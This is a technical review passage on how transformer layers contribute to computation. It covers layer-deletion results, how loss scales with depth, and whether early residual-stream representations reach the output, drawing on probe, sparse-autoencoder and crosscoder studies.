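The weak effects of late layers might be specific to language or to next-token prediction. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Mamaghan and colleagues repeated the deletion test on 26 protein language models from seven families. These models learn to predict the amino acids in a protein. Some predict the next amino acid, some fill in masked ones anywhere in the sequence, and others rebuild a heavily masked sequence over several rounds.

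A model that fills in masked positions has no "later tokens" in the usual sense. The researchers therefore masked 15% of the sequence, deleted a layer at a random subset of positions, and measured the effect at the masked positions where the layer was still in place. In most families, deleting late layers again had little effect on the rest of the computation. In the ESM2 family, the pattern was faint at 35 million parameters, clear at 150 million and stronger in larger models.

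Next-token prediction therefore isn't the cause, but where the weak layers are can differ between models. All the models that don't predict from left to right also had a region of weak effects among their early layers. In ESM3, which accepts both a protein's sequence and its structure, the earliest layers had the weakest effects. Its representations of sequence and structure stayed very similar through roughly the first 60% of its depth, and Siji and colleagues suggest that these layers mainly bring the two into a common form. ProGen3, which activates only some of its weights for each token, showed the usual pattern, but the pattern didn't become stronger with model size.

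### Three ways to use more layers

Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted performance across 132 base models on a public leaderboard, even after they accounted for width. This may seem odd if late layers contribute so little to later computation. The rate at which performance improves with depth might show what the extra layers do.

Liu and colleagues compare three possibilities. In compositional assembly, each layer builds more abstract features from those below it, and a deeper model adds new levels. In procedural assembly, each layer moves the stream a short step along a smooth path, so more layers allow smaller and more accurate steps. In ensemble averaging, every layer approximates the whole transformation and the errors average out.

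The researchers first measured the angle between the residual stream before and after each layer on about two million tokens of web text. In Pythia 410M, the first and last layers turned the stream by almost 90°, and most of the 22 layers between them turned it by about 26°. If the layers built successive levels of abstraction, simple tokens should stop changing early. Only 0.4% of tokens did, and those the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents.

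The average turn per middle layer was also roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, as we would expect if a deeper model divided the same work among more layers. Liu and colleagues therefore reject compositional assembly for most layers and tokens. The larger Pythia models, Qwen 2.5 and OPT gave similar results, except that OPT's last layer turned the stream less.

To separate the other two possibilities, they measured the angle between the updates of neighbouring layers. The updates were close to perpendicular, whereas successive steps on a smooth path would point in nearly the same direction. Averaging is compatible with this result if each layer's error is large compared with its useful part. Suppose each update is a shared useful vector plus an independent error, and two updates have a cosine of 0.1, or an angle of 84°. The error's squared length is then nine times that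 of the useful part. Adding 24 such updates reduces this ratio to $9/24$, or 0.375, because the useful parts all point the same way while the errors partly cancel.

### The rate at which loss falls with depth

Liu and colleagues then fitted a formula for the loss of a model with width $m$, $L$ layers and $D$ training tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + \mathcal{L}_0$$

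The first three terms are the losses due to limited width, depth and data. The constant $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the loss that would remain in a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent $\alpha_L$ determines how quickly extra layers reduce the depth term:

| Depth exponent | Depth term after doubling the layers once | Twice | Three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
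| 1.2 | 44% | 19% | 8% |
| 2 | 25% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.2% |

To cut the depth term to an eighth, a model needs eight times as many layers if the exponent is 1, but only twice as many if it is 3.

The data came from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained in 2022 to study how loss depends on size and data. Liu and colleagues left out the 40 points with the highest loss, which were mostly from early in training, and fitted the other 203. They got a depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 when they counted only the layers between the first and the last. The fitted losses were within 0.4% of the real ones on average. Both exponents are consistent with 1 and far from 3.

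The formula can fit the total loss well and still divide it incorrectly between depth and width. In the Chinchilla models, depth grew roughly as the 0.67 power of width, so deeper models were nearly always wider too, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The uncertainty estimates are also inconsistent. When the researchers refitted the formula to 200 random resamples of the data, the depth exponent averaged 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The resampled exponents should scatter around the original estimate of 1.2 about as widely as its standard error, so at least one of the two estimates is unreliable.

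The exponents determine how best to divide a fixed parameter budget between width and depth. A transformer of width $m$ and depth $L$ has about $12m^2L$ parameters, so a budget of $N$ gives $L \propto N/m^2$. If both exponents are 1, minimising the loss over $m$ makes depth proportional to width, and the width and depth terms then both fall as $N^{-1/3}$. Liu and colleagues note that this is close to the exponent of 0.34 for model size in the original Chinchilla study. The agreement is encouraging but not independent evidence, because both numbers describe the same models.

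### Students of smooth and random teachers

Both smooth steps and averaging can make the loss fall as a power of depth. To find the exponent for each, Liu and colleagues worked out how errors accumulate. Suppose each of $L$ layers makes an independent error of size $\varepsilon$. The total error is then about $\sqrt{L}\,\varepsilon$, and because the loss is flat at its minimum, it rises with the square of the total error:

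$$\text{depth-limited loss} \propto L\,\varepsilon^2$$

On a smooth path, a well-trained layer takes a straight step of length about $1/L$ and misses the path by about $1/L^2$, so the loss falls as $1/L^3$. In an ensemble, each layer's error is proportional to $1/L$, so the loss falls as $1/L$, as in the earlier variance argument.

They tested both cases with small networks that had residual MLP layers and no attention. "Student" networks with 6 to 48 layers learned to imitate the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network with 128 layers and random weights. In one version, all the teacher's layers had the same weights, so its stream followed a smooth path. In the other, each layer had independent weights, and the stream moved more like a random walk. In both versions, the students could learn different weights for each layer.

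With independent teacher layers, the depth exponent stayed close to 1. With identical ones, it started near 1 and approached 3 as training converged. The researchers also gave the students a more accurate step, which first estimates the midpoint and then uses it to compute the full step. This raised the exponent to about 4 for identical teacher layers but left it near 1 for independent ones, evidently because independent layers don't form a smooth curve for the step to follow.

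The students of the independent teachers also resembled language models internally. Their layers turned the residual stream by similar angles, the angles shrank in inverse proportion to depth, and neighbouring updates were nearly perpendicular. Liu and colleagues infer from this resemblance and the exponent that averaging probably explains how loss falls with depth in language models.

### What an exponent of 1 leaves open

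The smooth teacher also gave an exponent of 1 before training had converged, when each layer still takes its step in a slightly wrong direction. This produces an error of order $1/L$, as in an ensemble. Students converged especially slowly when the researchers sharpened the teacher's output distribution by dividing its logits by a small number. With the sharpest outputs, the students hadn't converged after 80,000 training steps.

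Language often has sharp targets too, because the next token can be almost certain. Liu and colleagues reply that their question is about depth after convergence, where a smooth process would give an exponent of 3. Their formula has a separate term for training data but none for the interaction between depth and training, so it can't represent the change in the depth exponent during training that they found in their own experiment with smooth teachers. Fitting briefly trained and heavily trained models separately would help check whether undertraining hides a smooth process. If it does, the exponent should be higher for the heavily trained models.

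The perpendicular updates are not decisive evidence for averaging either. Even the students that learned from smooth teachers had neighbouring updates that were far from parallel, although more aligned than in the other students. And perpendicular steps can be part of a process that corrects errors, as in steepest descent, a standard method for minimising a function $g$. At each point $x_k$, the method moves in the direction in which $g$ falls fastest. With an exact line search, it stops at the lowest point along that line, where the slope along the line is zero:

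$$\nabla g(x_{k+1})\cdot\nabla g(x_k) = 0$$

The next step follows the new gradient, so it is perpendicular to the previous step. Shewchuk (1994) derives this in full for quadratic functions in *An Introduction to the Conjugate Gradient Method*.

For example, take $g(x,y) = \tfrac12(x^2 + 9y^2)$, which has its minimum at the origin, and start at $(9, 1)$. The first step is $(-1.8, -1.8)$ and the second is $(-1.44, 1.44)$, which is perpendicular to it. Each step reduces the distance to the minimum by 20%, so 10.7% of the distance remains after ten steps. If we delete the first step and recompute the others, 13.4% remains, compared with 37% if the others keep their original values. The steps correct each other's errors even though each is perpendicular to the next.

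Transformer layers don't perform an exact line search, so this is only a counterexample. Right angles between neighbouring updates are evidence against a smooth path but not against error correction. In the example, the first and third steps are parallel, so measuring angles between updates two layers apart would be informative.

### Averaging within groups of layers

Llama's first half is harder to describe as one large ensemble, because its layers depend on each other. Liu and colleagues allow for this with a weaker kind of composition, in which layers may form groups that each have their own function. Within a group, several layers do similar work and average out each other's errors. A later group can then depend on an earlier one even though the layers within each group are interchangeable.

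We can't infer the number of groups from the exponent. Suppose a model has 32 layers in four groups of eight, and each group's squared error is inversely proportional to its size. Doubling the depth gives four groups of 16 and halves the error in every group, so the total error halves, as it would if all the layers formed a single ensemble.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the idea with causal tracing, a method for locating where a model uses a fact. They gave Pythia 12B a sentence that places the Space Needle in downtown Seattle and added noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name, which lowered the probability of "Seattle". Then they restored the original stream after one layer, at one token position, and measured how much of the probability returned. Restoring it worked in earlier layers at the tokens of the landmark's name and in later layers at the word "downtown". Many layers worked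 in each of these two regions, and the amount of recovery fluctuated from one layer to the next.

They interpret this spread as a sign that the layers in a region hold noisy copies of similar knowledge. But restoring the stream after a layer restores that layer's update and everything earlier layers wrote at that position. So a single layer could have written the fact, and restoring the stream after many later layers would still work as long as the fact remained there. The evidence is also limited to one sentence, because the five smaller models they tried gave "Seattle" almost no probability even without the noise.

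Their comparison with three other language models of 28 to 48 layers is more useful. In published results for those models, the two regions covered roughly the same share of the depth as in Pythia. Like the diagonal match between the two Qwen models, this suggests that deeper models extend existing stages instead of adding new ones. To show that the layers in a stage average their errors, researchers would have to delete the layers' updates. If they do average their errors, removing one layer's update should do little harm and leave the other updates in that stage unchanged, while removing all of the stage's updates should deprive later stages of the input they need.

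## Whether early representations reach the output unchanged

Deletion experiments don't test the persistence claim, that early representations reach the output unchanged. Finding that a model works almost as well without any one of its middle layers doesn't show that those layers simply pass on whatever reaches them. The claim also has three parts, which need separate evidence.

### Three parts of the persistence claim

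Suppose that an early layer detects whether a text is in French and represents the answer as a component of the residual stream. Let the unit vector $v$ be the direction of that component, and let $a = h_l\cdot v$ be its value. The claim that this representation persists has three parts. The weakest is decodability, which means that a decoder trained on the final stream can still recover $a$. Constancy is stricter, because the final stream must hold the same value in the same direction, so that $h_L\cdot v = a$. The third part is use, which means that changing this component in the late stream would change the prediction.

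If a feature's component $a$ along direction $v$ stays constant through the later layers, projecting the final stream onto $v$ recovers it. A feature can also be decodable without staying constant, because a later layer may move it to another direction, where a new decoder can recover it but the old one can't. Neither constancy nor decodability guarantees that the model uses the feature, since a component can reach the end intact in a direction that the unembedding ignores.

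The output can also depend on a feature that doesn't reach the final residual stream. If a middle layer uses the French feature to favour French words and a later layer removes that feature, it has still influenced the prediction.

### What the skip connection preserves

The persistence claim usually rests on the skip connection, the term $h_l$ in the layer equation that carries the stream past each layer's computation. Projecting the final stream onto $v$ shows how much this guarantees:

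$$h_L\cdot v = h_l\cdot v + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} f_k(h_k)\cdot v$$

The skip connection preserves the first term on the right but does not limit the sum, which contains everything that later layers write along the same direction. If the sum equals $-a$, the later layers have cancelled the feature. Any other nonzero value revises it. For example, a component of 1 may become 3, or it may become −1 and indicate the opposite.

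Even if the sum is zero, a growing stream can dilute the feature. Suppose the feature has length 1, the stream's norm rises from 10 to 100, and the output step would turn the feature into 2 logits at the lower norm. We can estimate the background by assuming that the rest of the stream spreads evenly over 4,096 dimensions, so its typical component in any direction is its norm divided by 64.

| | Stream norm 10 | Stream norm 100 |
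|---|---|---|
| Length of the feature | 1 | 1 |
| Length as a share of the stream's norm | 10% | 1% |
| Contribution to the logit after normalisation | 2 | 0.2 |
| Typical background in the same direction | 0.16 | 1.6 |

The skip connection has preserved the vector exactly, but the vector's effect on the logit has fallen by 90%. The background along the vector's direction is also now larger than the feature. A decoder could still recover the feature if the background is predictable from the rest of the stream. Later layers could also read the feature with larger weights, but they would have to learn those weights.

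*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a study of traits that pass from one language model to another during training, tracked the residual stream's component along a trait's direction through 28 layers. The component's mean value rose from 0.23 after the first layer to 156 after the 27th, mostly because the stream's norm grew. As a share of that norm, it was 0.19 at layer 8, 0.33 at layer 14 and 0.42 at both layer 16 and layer 24. A feature with a fixed absolute value makes up a shrinking share of a growing stream, so the trait avoided dilution from the middle of the model onwards only because later layers kept adding to it.

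### What deletion leaves open

Deleting a layer tests whether the measured output depends on that layer's update. Whether something an earlier layer wrote reaches the output unchanged is determined by the combined effect of all later updates, and neither result implies the other.

Suppose that 20 layers each remove 10% of a feature that the model no longer uses, so that only $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, of it reaches the output. Deleting any one of these layers raises that to 13.5% but doesn't change the prediction, because nothing uses the feature. Each deletion therefore looks harmless, even though the layers together remove most of the feature.

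A representation can also persist unchanged even when the layer that wrote it is essential. If the first layer writes the identity of the current token and no later layer changes it, deleting the first layer would still ruin the prediction.

### Updates that oppose the stream

To look for erasure, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* measures the cosine similarity between each layer's update, $f_l(h_l)$, and the residual stream it is added to, $h_l$. A negative value suggests that the layer erases part of what is already in the stream, a positive value suggests that it strengthens what is there, and a value near zero suggests that it writes something new.

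In Llama 3.1 70B, the first layer's cosine was near zero. The next few layers had mostly positive cosines, but most of the remaining layers in the first half had negative ones. The sign changed abruptly around the middle, and the second half strengthened what was in the stream. The pattern was similar in the other Llama and Qwen models. This suggests that content present at the midpoint is more likely to reach the output than content from the first few layers.

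The size of the effect depends on the update's length as well as its direction. An update with 30% of the stream's norm and a cosine of −0.2 reduces the stream's component along its existing direction by 6%. Ten such updates to that same component would leave 54% of it.

Csordás and colleagues caution that models probably store many features in overlapping directions, so a cosine with the whole stream may not correspond to the loss or gain of any feature. They also point out that if a layer both erases an old feature and writes a new one at right angles to the stream, the cosine shows only the erasure. A separate problem is that streams at different positions share a large common component, which the measure doesn't subtract. A negative cosine could therefore mean that a layer is shrinking this component and leaving the information about the text unchanged.

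### Attention heads that erase an earlier head

To show cancellation, researchers have to follow a particular vector. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, did so in a language model with four layers. If $b$ is the vector that a component writes and $h$ is the stream at some later point, their projection ratio is

$$\text{PR}(h, b) = \frac{h\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

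A ratio of 1 means that the stream contains the full amount of $b$, and 0 means that it contains none.

They measured the ratio for every component on 300 samples of training text. For one attention head in the first layer, the ratio was about 1 immediately after the head wrote its output, and it stayed there until the end of the second layer. It dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed 91% of the earlier head's output. In the middle half of cases, the figure ranged from 70% to 113%, so they sometimes removed more than the earlier head had written.

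The six heads were mostly responding to what the first head had written, rather than writing in the opposite direction for unrelated reasons. Janiak and colleagues tested this by removing the first head's output from the vectors that the six heads copy, while leaving it in the stream. The ratio after the third layer's attention was then 0.91.

This finding affects how we interpret the direct effects that many studies of repair use. When a later head cancels an earlier head's output, each still has its own direct effect, so both can look important. In one example, the model correctly completed a sentence about a cupboard, "either on the top or on the", with "bottom". The first-layer head seemed to favour "bottom" over "top", but this apparent effect was just as strong when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so it did not depend on the sentence.

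This is one head in a very small model, and Janiak and colleagues don't claim that erasure is equally common elsewhere. Patrawala and colleagues' finding that adjacent layers often oppose each other suggests that erasure also happens in larger models, though a layer can oppose another's update without removing nearly all of it.

### Decoding one feature at several depths

Lad and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each layer to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about a robbery. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. Because each layer had its own probe, a change in the direction that encodes the information can't explain the decline. The information became harder to read with any linear decoder, although a nonlinear one might still have found it. Lad and colleagues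 cite earlier studies of sentiment, truth and time that typically show the same rise and fall.

They attribute the end of this process to what they call residual sharpening, in which the last layers remove obsolete features. The many suppression neurons and larger MLP outputs in those layers fit this account. But a suppression neuron could lower the logits of a few tokens without cancelling anything an earlier layer wrote, and classifying a neuron as a suppression neuron doesn't involve comparing its output with earlier updates.

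The tuned lens is evidence that representations change between layers, because it needs a different map for each layer. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues compared layers by the covariance of the stream, which describes how its entries vary together. The less similar the covariances of two layers, the worse a lens trained on one worked on the other (a rank correlation of −0.78). The success of a separate lens for each layer shows that an early stream contains information about the final prediction. But it is little evidence about whether an early representation can still be decoded at the output, which requires the final stream to contain information about the early one.

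Researchers can also test whether a representation stays the same across layers by applying one layer's probe to another layer. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) did this for a model's preferences. Probes from layers 2 to 17 were nearly at right angles to those from layers 29 to 59 and predicted poorly when applied there. Within the later layers, the probes pointed in similar directions, and from about layer 26 onwards one layer's probe worked well on another. The paper concludes that a single preference axis stays stable across most of the network, but this describes the representation only from the middle layers onwards.

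The transfer of a probe is still weaker evidence than it seems. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) explains, in a comparison between models, that a probe detects only the component along its own direction, so it can keep working while the rest of the representation changes completely. A failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because the original component may still be there, but with so much new material in the same direction that the old probe can't separate the two.

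### Turning a feature or adding to it

A change in a feature's direction can be described as a rotation of the representation. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured such changes for 17 concepts, including formality and credibility, in 29 models. At each layer, he estimated the concept's direction by subtracting the average stream for sentences that don't express the concept from the average for matched sentences that do. He then divided each model's layers into segments, each around a layer where the two groups of sentences were especially well separated.

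The directions at the start and end of each concept's main segment had an average cosine of only 0.285. Noise in estimating the directions would alone have given about 0.97. The change over a single layer was smaller, with an average cosine of 0.828 between the last layer of a segment and the layer after it, excluding segments that ended at the model's last layer. Henry points out that this covers a single step and that he didn't measure whether a direction survives to the output. The study is a preprint by an independent researcher, who withdrew several of the first version's claims in the second.

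The cosine between a concept's early and late directions can be low even when the original component is intact. Suppose a concept starts as a component of length 1, and later layers leave it unchanged but add a component of length 3.4 at right angles to it. The cosine is then about 0.28. To tell rotation from addition, we need to measure how much of the original component remains, as the projection ratio does.

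Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, separates the two possibilities in 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small. Through most of the layers, the directions of different concepts turned together. A single rotation, fitted to the stream without using the concepts, predicted their movement from layer to layer well ($R^2 = 0.93$). The relationships between concepts therefore survived even though no concept kept its direction. CKA would not detect this change because rotations don't affect it, a limitation that Gahtan and colleagues warn about in their own measure of similar streams.

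The last few layers formed the final prediction differently. The best rotation explained only 38% of the change there, and most of the resulting state was new. These layers added the answer to the residual stream while carrying the earlier content forward. That content could reach the end of the model but have little direct effect on the output, because it lay in directions to which the unembedding gives little weight.

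### Matching features between layers

Researchers can follow one concept at a time with a probe, or thousands of features at once with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each stream as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, so they have to match a feature with one in the next layer's dictionary before they can say that it persists.

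*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) matched features in GPT-2 small by how closely their activations correlated over 10 million tokens. With a correlation threshold of 0.95, over half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and around 80% did in the later layers. Some lasted much longer. A feature for words about panic had a counterpart in each of the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between adjacent layers.

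A feature could seem to disappear because the next SAE failed to learn it. Balcells and colleagues therefore looked for the missing features in the part of the next stream that the SAE couldn't reconstruct, but found no sign of them. They suggest that the features may have split or merged. For example, a feature for Estonia in the third layer was almost never active unless two features in the second layer were also active, one for the Baltic region and one for certain place names. Information from an early layer can survive in this way even if no early feature stays unchanged.

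Estimates of how many features persist depend heavily on what counts as a match. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the same SAEs for GPT-2 small but compared the features' directions and treated a cosine of 0.3 as a match. It also tested Gemma 2 2B.

| Transition (layers numbered from 0) | GPT-2 small, features without a match | Gemma 2 2B, features without a match |
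|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to layer 1 | 86.8% | 82.8% |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 16.0% | 51.9% |
| Later layers | 30–40% | under 5% |

The change at the first transition fits the first layer's special role in deletion experiments. After that, far more features seem to persist than in Balcells and colleagues' study. But two vectors with a cosine of 0.3 share only 9% of their squared length, so a match this loose shows that the features are related without showing that they are the same.

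*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024), which matched features between layers, as evidence that most features remain relatively unchanged across layers. *Mechanistic Permutability* also tested whether matched features from a lower layer could replace the next layer's features. This raised the loss more than reconstructing either layer with its own SAE did, so the matched features weren't exact substitutes.

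Comparing directions can also miss a causal connection. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of features, one already in the residual stream and one in the MLP's update, that together produce a feature in the next layer. They removed the update feature and checked whether the next-layer feature changed by at least two standard deviations.

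In Pythia 160M, 38,125 combinations passed this test. In 88% of them, neither member of the pair had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the target. In a partial test on Gemma 3 4B, this was true of 54%. Droste and colleagues also found that removing features from the stream strongly changed the update feature in 92% of the pairs they tested. An early feature can thus influence later layers by changing what they write, even if no later feature resembles it.

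A crosscoder removes the need to match features across layers, because it learns one set of features from the residual stream at several layers together and gives each feature a separate direction at every layer (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A feature can then persist, change direction or appear at only some depths.

But a crosscoder doesn't show how a feature came to be in several layers. A later layer might have computed it again from the text after an earlier copy had disappeared. The training method also affects how long features seem to last. *fmxcoders* (2026) notes that nothing in the usual objective stops a feature from depending on a single layer. Its own method favours features that extend across several layers by hiding some layers during training, so we would expect it to find more of these features.

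Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts what the MLPs write at that layer and all later ones. In transcoders of this kind for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that most features that didn't correspond to a single neuron wrote more than 80% of their output, measured by norm, into later layers. A high share isn't surprising, since an early feature has many later layers to write to. But it suggests that early content often remains available partly because later MLPs write related content, and not only because the skip connection carries it forward.

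### Whether the output still uses the feature

Csordás and colleagues tested whether the model still uses a token's information at a given layer, with an intervention they call residual erasure. At one token position and one layer, they replaced the residual stream with that layer's average over many examples, which contains no information about the particular token. They left all other positions unchanged and measured the largest change in the model's predictions for the answer.

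On an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered about equally in the first half of Llama 3.1's layers, and erasing them in the second half had minimal effect. The result for the first half was less clear on a question that required two facts, but erasing tokens in the second half again had little effect. The Qwen 3 models used information from earlier tokens through more of their layers than Llama 3.1 did.

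By the middle layers of Llama, attention has apparently moved most of the information that later positions use from earlier ones. Whatever remains at the earlier positions could persist unchanged to the last layer without affecting the answer. The exception is the position where the model is making its current prediction, because the unembedding is applied to the residual stream there. The evidence comes from a few individual prompts.

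Oskin suggests that a model might keep much of its content in directions that the unembedding doesn't read because attention averages vectors from different positions. If those vectors contained next-token predictions, averaging would mix the predictions of neighbouring tokens. He tested this in his trained models by rotating the vectors that attention copies. A 10° rotation towards the final prediction did 64 times as much damage as one in a random direction. When each position kept its own vector instead of an average, the two rotations did almost equal damage.

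Features in early and late layers also affect the output by different routes. Cho and colleagues removed features that respond to a single word and measured the effect on that word's logit. On average, the logit fell in 178 of the 208 layers tested across seven combinations of model and SAE. Removing a feature from an early layer disrupted the layers after it, while removing one from a late layer changed the output directly. With one family of SAEs, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96 to 98% of the time, so whether a feature seems necessary depends partly on the SAE that defines it.

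### What each explanation implies for persistence

Negligible updates are the best evidence that a feature stays constant, but only across the layers that make them. A series of small updates can change a component by at most the sum of their lengths, which may be small compared with the stream but large compared with the feature. In a stream of norm 10, ten updates, each with 1% of that norm, could together remove a feature of length 1. Updates in random directions would hardly affect the feature, so it is at risk only if the layers' updates specifically oppose it. In many models, the largest updates come in the first and last layers, and a feature has to pass through the last layers to reach the output.

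If layers are duplicates, a later layer can recompute a feature after the original representation has been erased. Suppose layer 5 detects French text and layer 12 detects it again from the same words. A layer between them could erase the first copy, and a probe would still find the feature at both depths, possibly in the same direction. To tell whether the feature was preserved or recomputed, researchers would have to change its value after layer 5 and check whether its value after layer 12 also changes. If they change it to indicate English after layer 5 and it still indicates French after layer 12, layer 12 computed it separately.

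Of the three explanations, iterative refinement gives the least support to the idea that early representations reach the output unchanged, although it explains why deletion does so little harm. The layers may keep representing the same variable in the same direction, but they change its value. In the example where each of ten layers removes 30% of the remaining error, an early mistake of 1 shrinks to 0.03 by the end. Later layers can make up for a missing update by overwriting the early estimate, so the more completely they repair the damage, the less the final value depends on that estimate. The common words that lenses decode from the first layers fit this pattern, since later layers mostly replace them.

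In an ensemble, by contrast, each layer's contribution stays in the stream in full because later layers don't respond to it, but other layers can outweigh it. If an early layer adds 1 to a token's logit and ten later layers each subtract 0.3, the total is −2. Removing the early contribution would lower the logit to −3, but the model doesn't output the token either way. Layers in the second half of Llama depend only weakly on one another, so this kind of persistence is plausible there, at least for content that the first half has finished building.

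These differences suggest an experiment. Add a small amount $\delta$ of the feature at layer $l$, run the rest of the model, and measure how much of the change remains at the end:

$$G = \frac{(\tilde h_L - h_L)\cdot v}{\delta}$$

Here $\tilde h_L$ is the final stream after the change. $G$ is 1 if later layers leave the added component unchanged and 0 if they cancel it. The table gives the predictions for the simplest form of each explanation.

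| Explanation | $G$ | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible updates | About 1 | Depends on whether the output step reads the feature |
| Duplication | 1 for the altered copy, 0 for a separately computed copy | Small if the other copy is enough |
| Refinement, ten layers that each remove 30% of the error | 0.03 | Small |
| Ensembling | 1 | Full effect on the logits, but the top token may not change |

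Interpreting $G$ requires knowing the feature's late direction as well as its early one. If the feature has rotated, $G$ along the old direction may be close to zero even though the change survives in another direction. Training a decoder at each depth and comparing their directions would reveal this. In a related method, *ReSAE* (2026) fits an affine map from one layer's stream to a later layer's and treats what the map can't predict as new. The predictable part isn't necessarily old, though, because it also includes anything the intervening layers compute linearly from the earlier stream.

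Researchers could also test whether the prediction depends on the part of the feature that persists to late layers. They would change the feature in an early layer, then reset only its component in a late layer to the original value. If the prediction also returns to its original value, the early change affected the output through that component. If it doesn't, the change acted through something else that later layers computed from it.

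Janiak and colleagues came closest to testing this when they blocked the erasure of one head's output and measured how much of it then remained. Steering experiments add a direction to the stream and observe the model's behaviour, but don't measure what happens to the direction in between. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, the trait's component was positive at every layer on all 20 test prompts. But adding a trait direction at the same nominal strength induced the trait in only 1, 4 and 6 of 300 cases at layers 8, 14 and 16, compared with 225 at layer 24. We can't tell from these counts alone whether later layers removed a direction added early or carried it to the end without using it.
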